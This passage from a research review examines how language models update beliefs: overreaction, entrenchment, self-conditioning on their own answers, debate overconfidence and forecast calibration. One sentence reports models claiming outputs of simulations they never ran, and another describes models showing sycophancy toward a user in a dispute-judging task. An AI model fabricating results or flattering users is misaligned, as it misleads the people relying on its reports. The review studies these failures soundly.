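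Reasoning largely removed the problem. When three of the open models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the total. They then weighted the 64 tosses as if there were 58 to 67, whether the tosses were written out or summarised. If a model miscounted, it based its answer on the wrong count. Of the three proprietary models Li and colleagues also tested, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 valued both forms at close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the written-out record.

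Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar improvement in a more complicated task. They invented families of proteins and experiments to distinguish them, then gave the model each family's prior probability and the likelihood of each experimental result for each family. Without reasoning, models strayed far from the correct posterior, and assigned the right family a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian who chose her own experiments. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the correct posterior, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the ideal Bayesian throughout.

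In a harder version, the exact answer required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly without tools, and models in this version often reported the output of simulations they had never run. Once it could run Python code, Gemini matched the ideal Bayesian here too.

The models Akke and colleagues tested also reasoned at length but overreacted, probably because the prompts did not specify how much a good result for one combination implies about the others. Reasoning helps a model calculate an update once the strength of the evidence is given, but in most real problems judging that strength is the hard part. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

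### Patients and opponents

A doctor can rarely say exactly how much a change in a patient's breathing should alter a forecast. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked models to estimate the chance that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They took the records of 2,000 patients and, for a controlled test on one model, Qwen3-8B, altered the latest breathing measurements to show the patient improving or worsening by matched amounts.

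| Strength of the new evidence | Average rise when worse | Average fall when better | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points | 4.8 points |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points | 12.1 points |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points | 19.7 points |

The model updated in the right direction in at least 87% of cases, and it updated more when the evidence was stronger. Irrelevant additions to the record had no effect. But the model updated more on bad news than on good news, and this gap grew with the strength of the evidence.

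Part of the gap arises because a risk of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. When Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, subtle improvements had a slightly larger effect than subtle deteriorations. Moderate and strong deteriorations still had the larger effect, so this limit does not explain the whole gap.

It is harder to say whether this is a mistake. The researchers matched the changes in the measurements by size, but changes of equal size need not be equally informative. A sharp drop in oxygen may be stronger evidence that a patient needs a ventilator than an equal rise is that the patient doesn't. The model was also poor at the task, with a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. The asymmetry would be a clear fault if it made the estimates too high on average across real patients,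 because the drift would then be predictable. M might not detect this drift, since a general rise in the estimates changes the intercept of the line more than its slope.

In a second test, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's current data fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate they supplied to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points, which they regard as harmful dependence on the prior. When they gave the model its own previous estimates, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. M makes sense only when the prior is a belief the model formed from evidence, so it doesn't suit a test where the experimenters supply an arbitrary number. The new estimate rises by only about 0.3 points for each point added to the prior, so it is nearly always lower than a high supplied prior. A regression of the updates on the supplied priors would therefore have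 a slope of about −0.7, which looks like strong overreaction even though the new estimate depends on the prior.

BayesBench also includes a medical task in which models sort patients into four levels of urgency as symptoms emerge over several messages. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models' estimates moved towards both ends of the scale. Models classed between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies, and larger models tended to shift cases at the next level down, "observation", towards "routine".

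How a model receives evidence can also affect its judgment. In another BayesBench task, models judged who was at fault in personal disputes posted on Reddit. They blamed the poster less when they learned the facts by talking with a simulated version of the poster than when they read the same facts in a neutral account. The largest models corrected much of this bias as they received more facts. The bias is a form of sycophancy, and it could raise or lower M depending on whether the model began on the user's side.

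In games with hidden information, an opponent's actions are also evidence. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, had Llama-3.1-70B play two-player poker and asked it 1,084 times for its beliefs about hidden cards. They compared its answers with the odds from the cards alone and with a Bayesian posterior that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the odds from the cards alone, but only by 0.014 on a distance measure that runs from 0 to about 1. It gave weak hands a probability of 17%, compared with 66% in the reference calculation.

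Ilanyan and Jain describe this as belief inertia. The term fits poorly, because the model's updates were three to six times too large and had almost no relation to what the opponent's actions implied, with a correlation of about 0.06. The model's beliefs were not entrenched, and its updates resembled those of the reasoner who draws lots. Random variation of this sort can produce a negative M without any overreaction to the evidence.

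Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a different problem in longer games. They trained simple statistical models to estimate what information a language model held about its opponent, using the language model's internal activations. These estimates drifted away from Bayesian updating as the game went on, and the researchers warn of under-reaction over time. The estimates also depended too heavily on the first and most recent rounds. A reader could not find these estimated beliefs in the model's text, and in four of five tasks the model's stated answers were less accurate than the estimates. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to overreact.

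### Reasoning alone and reacting to data

The results may conflict because models entrench when they reason alone and overreact when they receive new data. Akke and colleagues say their findings complement reports of entrenchment without data. They note that researchers had observed entrenchment only where models knew a lot about the subject and received no data, and overreaction only where models knew nothing and the data were weak. Their own study tested models that knew a lot about the subject and received weak data, and these models overreacted. The table sorts the main results in the same way.

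| Study | What the model has beforehand | New evidence | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | General knowledge | None | Its own reasoning | Mostly entrenchment |
| Akke and colleagues, named chemicals | Knowledge of chemistry | A few noisy results | Experiments it chose | Overreaction |
| Akke and colleagues, cars and trees | Almost nothing | A few noisy results | Experiments it chose | Overreaction |
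| Samanta and colleagues, coins | Almost nothing | Up to 100 flips | List of outcomes | Small models too moderate, large ones too extreme |
| Li and colleagues, no reasoning | 64 tosses | 16 tosses | List of outcomes | Overreaction after a full record, either error after a summary |
| Filbry and colleagues, with reasoning | Stated prior | Results of stated strength | Experiments it chose | Nearly correct |
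| Zeng and Zhang | Earlier risk estimate | Altered measurements | Patient record | Larger response to bad news |
| Ilanyan and Jain | Odds from the cards | Opponent's actions | Opponent | Large updates, barely related to the evidence |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Rules of the game | Many rounds of play | Opponent | Under-reaction over time |

The strength of the prior seems to matter least, since Akke and colleagues found similar overreaction with and without chemical knowledge. Signal strength may matter more. They cite Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), who found that models, like people, overreact to weak signals in card-drawing tasks. People also underreact to strong signals, and if models do too, the same model could overreact to one noisy experiment and underreact to a decisive one. The clinical study cannot test this because, although the model responded more to stronger evidence, there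 is no correct answer to show whether it responded too much or too little.

Several results do not fit the explanation. Despite having fresh data, small models updated too little on coin flips, some larger models gave a summary too much weight, and models in long games became less responsive. The models that reasoned their way to nearly correct answers also received data and did not overreact. The explanation does fit a narrower pattern, in which a model tends to give too much weight to a few noisy results when it isn't told how much they prove.

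Even the difference between He and colleagues' results and Akke and colleagues' results has other possible causes. Akke and colleagues used newer models, spread each belief over many options and had their judge rate each round separately. Any of these could lower M, while their correction for noise would raise it. A fair comparison would measure both kinds of update in the same model on the same problem. Akke and colleagues have published their models' reasoning, so a researcher could have a judge rate it paragraph by paragraph and calculate M both within each round, where no data arrive, and between rounds. If the explanation is right, M should be positive within rounds and negative between them.

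Forecasting would allow a similar test. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes the EvolveCast benchmark, in which a model gives a forecast before and after reading a news item, with the Metaculus community's forecasts as a reference. M calculated on those changes would be much more comparable to He and colleagues' forecasting results than anything from a laboratory dataset.

The two patterns might also come from the same flaw. Li and colleagues propose that a model keeps no running count of its evidence and judges how firm a belief is by rereading the text in front of it. It would then give too much weight to a list of new results. If the text is its own argument for an answer, it might treat that argument as further evidence, although it has received none, and its belief would move further in the direction it already leaned. None of these studies tests the idea directly, but if it is right,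 hiding a model's earlier paragraphs from it should reduce entrenchment, just as hiding past results reduced context-stickiness.

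## How a model's own earlier answers pull its later beliefs

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on everything before it in the prompt and the reply. If it wrote two paragraphs ago that the contractor has a good record, that sentence is now part of its input. The sentence has the same form as a fact supplied by the user, apart from the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. One explanation of entrenchment is therefore that a model treats its own tentative claims as further evidence for them.

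Some of what a model writes should change its beliefs. If it works out in one paragraph that the remaining track will take 14 months to lay, it has good reason to use that figure in the next. But a sentence that only rephrases an earlier judgement adds no new information, so a Bayesian would not update on it.

### Counting the same reason twice

In the tram example, the prior is 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3. Suppose two-thirds of contractors who finish on time have a good record, compared with one-third of those who finish late. A good record then doubles the odds and a bad one halves them. A reasoner who counts the record k times multiplies or divides the odds by 2 to the power k.

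| Times counted | Odds after a good record | Belief | Odds after a bad record | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once (correct) | 14 to 3 | 0.824 | 7 to 6 | 0.538 |
| Twice | 28 to 3 | 0.903 | 7 to 12 | 0.368 |
| Three times | 56 to 3 | 0.949 | 7 to 24 | 0.226 |

Double counting pushes beliefs too far in both directions. Whether it looks like overreaction or entrenchment depends on when the researcher takes the first reading. Suppose a model's beliefs start at 0.70 on half of the questions and at 0.30 on the other half. If the first reading comes before the model considers the record and the second after it has counted the record twice, M is −0.14. If the first reading comes after the model has counted the record once, M is +0.20, because the second count mostly moves beliefs further in the direction they already lean. He and colleagues took their readings within a reply, while Akke and colleagues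 took theirs before and after new data, so double counting could in principle produce both results.

A model can make the same mistake with its own answers. Suppose it believes "on time" with probability 0.70, writes "on time" with that probability and "late" otherwise, and then treats what it wrote as advice from an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time. Its belief rises to 0.845 after "on time" and falls to 0.50 after "late". With a real adviser, these changes would average zero, because the adviser would say "on time" 58% of the time. The model writes "on time" 70% of the time, because its answer comes from the belief that the answer is supposed to test. Its average belief therefore rises to 0.741, and with priors split between 0.70 and 0.30, M is +0.21.

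### Showing and hiding the first answer

The best evidence that models do something like this comes from an experiment that would be impossible with people, because they remember what they have just answered. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the options, rescaled to match how often it was right. They then asked it for a final answer, either showing its first answer or replacing it with "xx".

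The second prompt also contained advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blanked out. The researchers had invented this other model, so they could pair every question with every kind of advice. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. The conditions without advice give the cleanest comparison of its confidence. With the answer hidden, Gemma's average confidence was within 0.001 of what it should have been, so it could still work out the right confidence from scratch. With the answer visible, its confidence was 0.21 too high. An increase of that size would take a confidence of 0.75 to 0.96, which multiplies the odds by eight. Agreement from an independent adviser would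 justify that increase only if the adviser were right 89% of the time.

Gemma also reacted too strongly to opposition. If its belief in its own answer is 0.75, the odds are 3 to 1. When an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the ideal update reduces those odds to 9 to 7, or a belief of 0.56. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma's first answer was hidden, its updates were 2.58 times the ideal size after opposing advice and 1.10 times after supporting advice.

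A Bayesian who wants to be right should switch to the adviser's answer only if the adviser is more likely to be right than she is. Gemma usually switched even when its own answer was much more likely to be right.

| Stated accuracy of opposing adviser | A Bayesian switches if her confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
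| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

With two options, an adviser who is right 50% of the time does no better than chance, as the prompt stated. Gemma still usually gave up an answer to which it had assigned a 70% probability of being correct.

### How stubbornness and deference can coexist

These two errors are compatible because they have different triggers. Showing a model its own answer raises its confidence in that answer, while opposing advice lowers that confidence too much, whether or not the answer is visible. Kumaran and colleagues found that, even after accounting for the boost from visibility, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.0 times as much as it should have.

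In the example, the belief starts at 0.75 and should ideally fall by 0.19 in response to opposition, to 0.56. With its answer hidden, Gemma's belief would fall by about 0.48, to near 0.27. With the answer visible, it would gain 0.21 and lose about 0.38, ending near 0.58. That is close to the ideal, although both parts of the update are wrong. These figures apply average effects to a single case, so they are only a rough guide.

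The researchers also found both effects in other models. They could not measure o1-preview's confidence because OpenAI does not release the necessary probabilities.

| Model | Fall in changes of mind when the answer is visible | Rise in confidence | Opposing update ÷ ideal | Supporting update ÷ ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 0.21 | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 0.20 | 3.40 | 1.26 |
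| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 0.14 | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | – | – | – |

The balance between the two errors varies by model. When the models could see both their own answer and opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B was overconfident by 0.086 and GPT-4o was underconfident by 0.250. Gemma 3 27B was off by only 0.007, so a test of that condition alone would have found no problem.

These models gave too much weight to opposing evidence but barely overreacted to supporting evidence, so their bias is narrower than the overreaction to all new evidence in the previous section. Kumaran and colleagues therefore conclude that their models show no confirmation bias in the sense of favouring evidence that agrees with them. They concede that they could not test this properly when the answer was visible, because confidence was then usually above 0.9 and had little room to rise.

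### Why the visible answer matters

Gemma did not simply copy whatever answer it saw. The researchers tested this by asking it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replacing its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the inserted wrong answer in 74.5% of cases but its own correct answer in only 8.8%.

The effect hardly changed when the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the model no longer needed the knowledge stored in its weights (the numbers fixed by training). The model changed its mind 33.2% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and 17.2% of the time when it was visible. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on text in the prompt outweighing stored knowledge.

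The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 31.3% of cases when that answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. So the effect can't be explained just by the model treating any claim in its context as evidence. The model seems to give an answer extra weight because it is labelled as its own. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a drive for self-consistency, but the label may also have changed how reliable the answer seemed, since the prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown.

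The experiment shows that a visible answer affects later confidence, but it tested only short answers to factual questions. A chain of thought may contain no explicit answer until the end. Hiding or relabelling a model's own paragraphs would extend the test to reasoning. Akke and colleagues removed past results, but this can't replace such a test because it removed data as well as traces of earlier choices.

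### Asking the same question many times

Another way to study self-conditioning is to let a model generate a long series of answers and check whether its predictions drift. A Bayesian's predictions can change a lot within any one series. If she knows nothing about a coin, she should put the chance of heads on the second flip at two-thirds after imagining that the first lands heads, and at one-third after imagining tails. The average is still one-half, because she has learned nothing about the real coin. A single series can therefore follow its first answer closely without violating the martingale property, which is violated only if the average across many series drifts.

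*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* applied this test to models from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families. In its motivating example, a company has drug trial results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a model to fill in the rest. The generated results should not change the average prediction. If they do, the model has created knowledge from nothing, which the paper calls an "introspective hallucination".

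The main coin test gave the models 50 flips to continue. Most models passed when they generated 25 more flips, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 more flips. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on sentences about patients' symptoms.

The paper points out that small risks of a slip add up, so a model can fail over a long series even if its earlier answers do not pull its later ones. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip will go wrong at least once in 22% of series of 25 flips and in 63% of series of 100. The tests also compare average predictions and correlations with those of a Bayesian, so a failure does not show that beliefs moved towards the first answer.

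*From Drift to Coherence*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question up to 100 times in one reply, sampling each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the options. They instructed the models not to base an answer on the previous ones. In the detailed example, which used Llama and a common-sense question, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

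The researchers suggest that a model can infer little about its own uncertainty from a few answers, but can see from a longer list whether it keeps choosing one option or switches between several. They compare the early phase to the "burn-in" of a statistical simulation, the initial stretch that analysts discard because the results have not yet stabilised. They note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove that it holds.

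The study measures the distance between earlier and later predictions, which is the same whether the favoured option gains or loses probability, so it does not show that the drift runs towards the first answer. A pull towards whichever answer came first could leave the average unchanged, as in the coin example. The results are evidence that the models' early predictions are incoherent, but not that they are entrenched.

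### Seed answers and a self-consistency loss

The simpler of the study's two proposed remedies is to ask the question several times in separate conversations and insert the answers into the prompt as seeds before the model begins its list. The model still conditions on its own output, but the seeds are independent of one another, so a split of four votes for A and one for C indicates some doubt that a single A would not.

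The other remedy is further training with a self-consistency loss, a penalty for disagreement between early and late predictions. The researchers generate several continuations of the same list of answers, average the predictions at an earlier and a later position, and calculate

loss = −Σ late(a) × log early(a)

where the sum runs over the answer options a. The late prediction is a fixed target, so training moves the early prediction towards it. The positions range from the first to the sixth answer, where most of the drift occurs.

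Both remedies reduced the drift, and combining them worked best. The next table shows the effect on Llama's answers. The Brier scores add up the squared errors for all options, so they run from 0 to 2 and can't be compared with the scores for yes-or-no questions.

| Test and measure | Repeated answers, no seeds | Five seeds | Extra training and five seeds | One direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
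| CommonsenseQA, accuracy | 50.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, Brier | 0.643 | 0.432 | 0.330 | 0.345 |
| AI2-ARC, accuracy | 62.6% | 80.7% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| AI2-ARC, Brier | 0.522 | 0.328 | 0.287 | 0.298 |
| TinyMMLU, accuracy | 46.0% | 61.2% | 62.2% | 61.2% |
| TinyMMLU, Brier | 0.625 | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.563 |

The large gains in accuracy are relative to unseeded repetition, which did much worse than asking once. Seeds mostly reversed the harm done by the unusual prompt. Compared with a direct answer, extra training with seeds improved Llama's Brier score on all three tests, but by 0.05 at most. For OLMo-3-7B, the direct answer had a slightly better Brier score on two tests. On the third, the direct answer appears far worse, at 0.944, but that figure is incompatible with the accuracy and average log loss in the same results.

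A more basic problem with using the self-consistency loss to treat entrenchment is that it can leave the final belief just as extreme. If a model's own output raises its belief from 0.70 to 0.97, training its early prediction to match the late one would make it start at 0.97. Its updates would no longer be predictable and M would fall to zero, but it would still end at 0.97. *From Drift to Coherence* warns that the method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct.

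### One-sided reasons

In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Wan, Jia and Li tested whether a model's initial beliefs bias its chain of thought. They measured those beliefs as the probabilities that three small models (Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B) assigned to each answer option before any reasoning. They then separated errors in writing the reasoning from errors in drawing an answer from it.

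In the main example, Mistral answered common-sense questions. When its initial belief was stronger, its reasoning tended to be shorter, with more explanation of the favoured answer and less argument against the alternatives. The reasoning was also more likely to support the original choice. When the model was confidently wrong, most of its errors came from the reasoning it wrote, which its final answers followed fairly reliably. Reasoning slightly lowered Mistral's accuracy on these questions, from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra problems, where a calculation can contradict a first impression.

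This suggests that a model's beliefs can become entrenched even when it isn't rereading its earlier answer. The model had not written its initial answer down, so its leaning must have influenced which reasons it wrote. The two effects could reinforce each other if the model writes a biased selection of reasons and then counts them more than once.

But Wan and colleagues report correlations, and an easy question can produce both a confident answer and a short explanation. They reduce this problem by comparing questions of similar difficulty or confidence, though an intervention would be stronger evidence. For example, a researcher could give the model equally good reasons for the other answer and measure how far its belief moves.

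### Rising confidence in debates and conversations

Debates offer a clearer standard of correctness, because only one side can win. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models argue about policy over three rounds and privately state their chance of winning after each speech. Average confidence rose from 72.9% to 83.3%. When each model debated an identical copy of itself, it rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, although the two sides' chances must average 50%. Even when the models were told in the prompt that their chance was exactly 50%, average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

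Each debater stated its confidence before seeing its opponent's latest speech, so it had always seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. This imbalance could explain why confidence starts too high, but not why it keeps rising. If every speech counted equally, each new round would add one speech to both sides and leave the odds unchanged. The models must have given more weight to their own later speeches than to their opponents', or become more confident for some other reason.

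Prasad and Nguyen never hid a model's own speeches from it, so their experiment does not identify the cause. The models had been told to argue for one side and may have carried that role into their private estimates. They also failed to yield to their opponents, whereas the models in the latitude experiment yielded too easily to a one-letter answer from a supposed adviser. A debate opponent has an obvious reason to disagree, which may make its arguments easier to dismiss.

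*DERELAB* found confirmation bias in conversations that involved no debate. The conversations use invented words, so a model cannot rely on what it knows about real things. The test compares the model's accuracy on new facts that support its previous answer with its accuracy on new facts that defeat that answer.

This comparison does not separate the influence of earlier answers from a failure to update on new facts. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% when the new fact supported an earlier "yes" and 0% when it defeated one. This is the largest possible gap, even though the model gives its earlier answers no weight. Repeating the test with the earlier answers hidden but the facts kept would show how much of the gap those answers cause.

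### Where the habit might come from

No one has yet established why models favour their own answers. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to defer to others, which might explain why they overreact to opposition but not why seeing their earlier answer makes them more confident in it. They also point to similar behaviour in people. For example, when participants in perception experiments first judge which way a field of dots is moving, their later estimates of its exact direction lean towards that judgement.

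Models may copy confirmation bias from the human text they learn from. Much of that text is one-sided because people often write an essay after they have made up their minds. A model that learns to continue such essays would learn that one paragraph in favour of a claim usually follows another. Human debaters are also overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, close to the models' opening estimates against copies of themselves.

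None of these experiments tests whether the models' behaviour comes from human text, and a resemblance between people and models doesn't show that it does. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* offers slight evidence against the idea. On coin flips, the largest GPT-3 model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, kept closer to the martingale property than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had. If the problem came entirely from human text, the later training should not have made it worse. But those models differ in many other ways, and drift on coin flips isn't the same as confirmation bias. A proper test would train otherwise identical models on either one-sided or balanced arguments, then show them their first answers or hide them.

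## Accuracy, calibration and training against overconfidence

Moving a belief away from 0.5 makes it less accurate if it was already calibrated and more accurate if it was too cautious. The Brier score measures the cost of both errors. If events happen with frequency f and a forecaster gives each of them the probability p, her expected score is

f × (1 − f) + (p − f)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the events, which she can't reduce by choosing a different p. The second is the penalty for choosing a p that differs from f.

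| Stated probability | Score if events happen 60% of the time | Score if events happen 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

When a model's forecast drifts from 0.6 to 0.8, its expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.28 if the events happen 60% of the time, but improves from 0.20 to 0.16 if they happen 80% of the time. The drift helps whenever the events happen more than 70% of the time, because 0.8 is then closer than 0.6 to the actual frequency.

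Calibration is only one part of accuracy. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses the standard split of the Brier score into uncertainty, reliability (the penalty for miscalibration) and resolution (the credit for separating likely events from unlikely ones). In the tram example, the reasoner who never updates is as well calibrated as the correct Bayesian, but she misses the resolution credit of 0.067 for listening to the engineer. The reasoner who forgets the prior gets the full credit, and her miscalibration penalty is only 0.017.

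### Why forecasters extremize on purpose

Averages of several forecasts tend to be too cautious. Suppose the prior probability that the tram line will open on time is 0.50, and two engineers inspect different parts of it. Each is right 80% of the time, and each concludes that the line will open on time, so both put the probability at 0.80, and their average is also 0.80. But two independent verdicts multiply the odds by 16, which justifies a probability of 0.94. If both engineers had read the same report instead, 0.80 would be right.

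Forecasters can correct for this by multiplying the log-odds of the average by a coefficient d:

corrected log-odds = d × original log-odds

The value of d should be 2 for the two independent engineers and 1 for the two who read the same report. A common compromise is the square root of 3, about 1.73, which moves 0.60 to 0.67, 0.70 to 0.81 and 0.90 to 0.98.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) applied this correction to a forecasting system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system searches the news and makes ten separate forecasts for each question. On 498 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark, averaging the ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single forecast to 0.1140, and extremizing the average improved it further, to 0.1076. When the researchers instead estimated the coefficient from a different set of questions, the score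 was 0.1104, which kept a little over half the gain from extremizing. The right amount of extremizing evidently varies from one set of questions to another.

Alur and colleagues think that language models hedge towards 0.5 because of their training on human preferences. However, they found that a coefficient of 1.72 worked best for the median forecasts of human superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records. Superforecasters have had no such training, so at least some of the caution probably comes from combining forecasters who know different things. The best coefficient for the AI system was higher, at 2.27, so it may have an additional tendency to hedge.

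The two examples given of OpenAI's o3 hedging are weak evidence that it hedges. In one, o3 gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over the next month, and the index rose. But the index had risen in about 61% of past months, a figure included in o3's output, so 60% was a reasonable forecast. In the other, o3 gave a 97% chance that a swimming record would survive a month that included the Paris Olympics. The record survived, but a forecast of 100% would have improved o3's score by only 0.0009.

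The same correction did not help with newer forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the coefficient of 1.73 to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. The Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They do not report whether the difference could be due to chance. Lowering every probability towards zero improved the score to 0.1498, which suggests that some of the forecasts were too high. Extremizing makes that error worse when the forecast is above 0.5, because it raises the forecast further.

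### Too timid or too bold?

Single forecasts are more often overconfident. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found this in most models, especially for events they rated as likely. Qwen-32B, for example, gave probabilities near 100% to events that happened only half the time. But the prompt could reverse the error. With a narrative prompt, two Claude Sonnet models gave a 50% chance to events that happened 80% of the time. By the formula above, the penalty for that error is 0.09, the same as for a forecast of 90% when the right figure is 60%.

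Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports that five models were severely overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Forecasting the base rate of 40% for every question would have earned a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, at 0.227, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.433.

GPT-5.2 probably didn't follow the instructions correctly. The prompt specified an answer of "yes" or "no", followed by the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave only one probability below 50%. If it had answered "yes" in all the other cases, it would have been right about 40% of the time, but Nel reports an accuracy of 65.3%. The model must therefore have answered "no" to many questions while giving a figure above 50%. These figures were presumably its confidence in "no", but they were scored as confidence in "yes". The results for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2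 and Qwen3 show a smaller mismatch of the same kind, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 show almost none. Claude's lead may partly reflect its ability to follow the instructions.

Comparing each model's accuracy with its average confidence in the outcome it rates more likely avoids most of this problem. All five models are still overconfident, including Claude Opus 4.5 by 4.5 percentage points, GPT-5.2 by 15 and Qwen3 by 16.

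These results are compatible with those of Alur and colleagues. Nel's prompt gave the models only the question and its resolution rules, and each model answered once. The Bridgewater system read the news, which justifies more confidence, and then averaged ten forecasts, which makes the result less confident. Extremizing could easily help the Bridgewater system's forecasts and harm those of Nel's models.

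### Does entrenchment make forecasts worse?

He et al. tested whether the Martingale Score (M) predicts accuracy by comparing set-ups, each made up of one model, one system prompt and one reasoning method, on more than 100 questions of one type. Set-ups with a larger absolute value of M tended to have worse Brier scores. When models reasoned alone about forecasts, an M of zero corresponded to a Brier score just under 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5, and an M of 0.04 corresponded to a score above 0.25. The relation also appeared in regressions that controlled for question type, reasoning method, model and prompt.

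He and colleagues claim a positive correlation "across all setups" in the caption to their main figure, but they say in the limitations section that they did not demonstrate one for paper reviews. They suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth. Opinions have no outcomes to compare them with, so the evidence for the correlation comes only from forecasting.

Even there, the absolute value of M combines two faults. A larger absolute value meant more entrenchment for models forecasting alone, but usually more apparent overreaction in the forecasting debates, where most scores were negative. An imprecise estimate of M also tends to have a larger absolute value than a precise one, even if the true slope is zero.

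He et al. write that they demonstrated the "causality" of entrenchment and accuracy, but a regression across set-ups can't establish that. Replies that quickly settle near 0 or 1 on the correct side will have good Brier scores, and they will also tend to have a low M, because beliefs near the limits have little room to move further out. Set-ups in which the model knows more could therefore look both more accurate and less entrenched, even if the drift itself didn't reduce accuracy. Controls for the model and the prompt remove only part of this difference.

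The drift could explain only a small increase in Brier score. Suppose a calibrated belief of 0.70 drifts away from a pivot of 0.5 for six steps. With an M of 0.04 it reaches 0.75, which raises the expected Brier score by 0.003, and with an M of 0.10 it reaches 0.85, which raises it by 0.024. An M of 0.04 could therefore raise a set-up's Brier score above 0.25 only if the score was already very close to that.

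The study's closest thing to an experiment is the prior-conforming prompt, which doubled the average M on forecasts. Beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth on average without this prompt, but not with it. Since the researchers imposed the prompt, differences between models can't explain the change. But the prompt also forbade any mention of opposing arguments, and that alone could harm accuracy. A cleaner experiment would keep a reply's arguments the same and remove only the sentences that repeat its conclusion.

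### Longer reasoning and calibration

If each step of reasoning adds to the drift, longer reasoning should make a model more overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found some support for this. As models reasoned longer, their accuracy rose and then levelled off, while their confidence kept growing. The effect varied by model. OpenAI's o3-mini became more overconfident, while Claude's overconfidence stayed about the same.

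The study also found that longer reasoning made models more confident in their wrong answers, but this is a less reliable sign of overconfidence. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, and longer reasoning raises both figures to 90%. The model is perfectly calibrated in both cases, yet its average confidence in its wrong answers has risen by 20 percentage points.

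*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found a sharper effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers asked the model to predict how confident experts were in statements about climate science and about causes of cancer. The model overstated the experts' confidence in the climate statements by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 reasoning tokens. On the cancer statements, the overstatement rose from 15.6% without reasoning to 35.6% with 320 tokens. Because these figures measure disagreement with the experts rather than how often the statements were true, they are weaker evidence about calibration than resolved forecasts would be.

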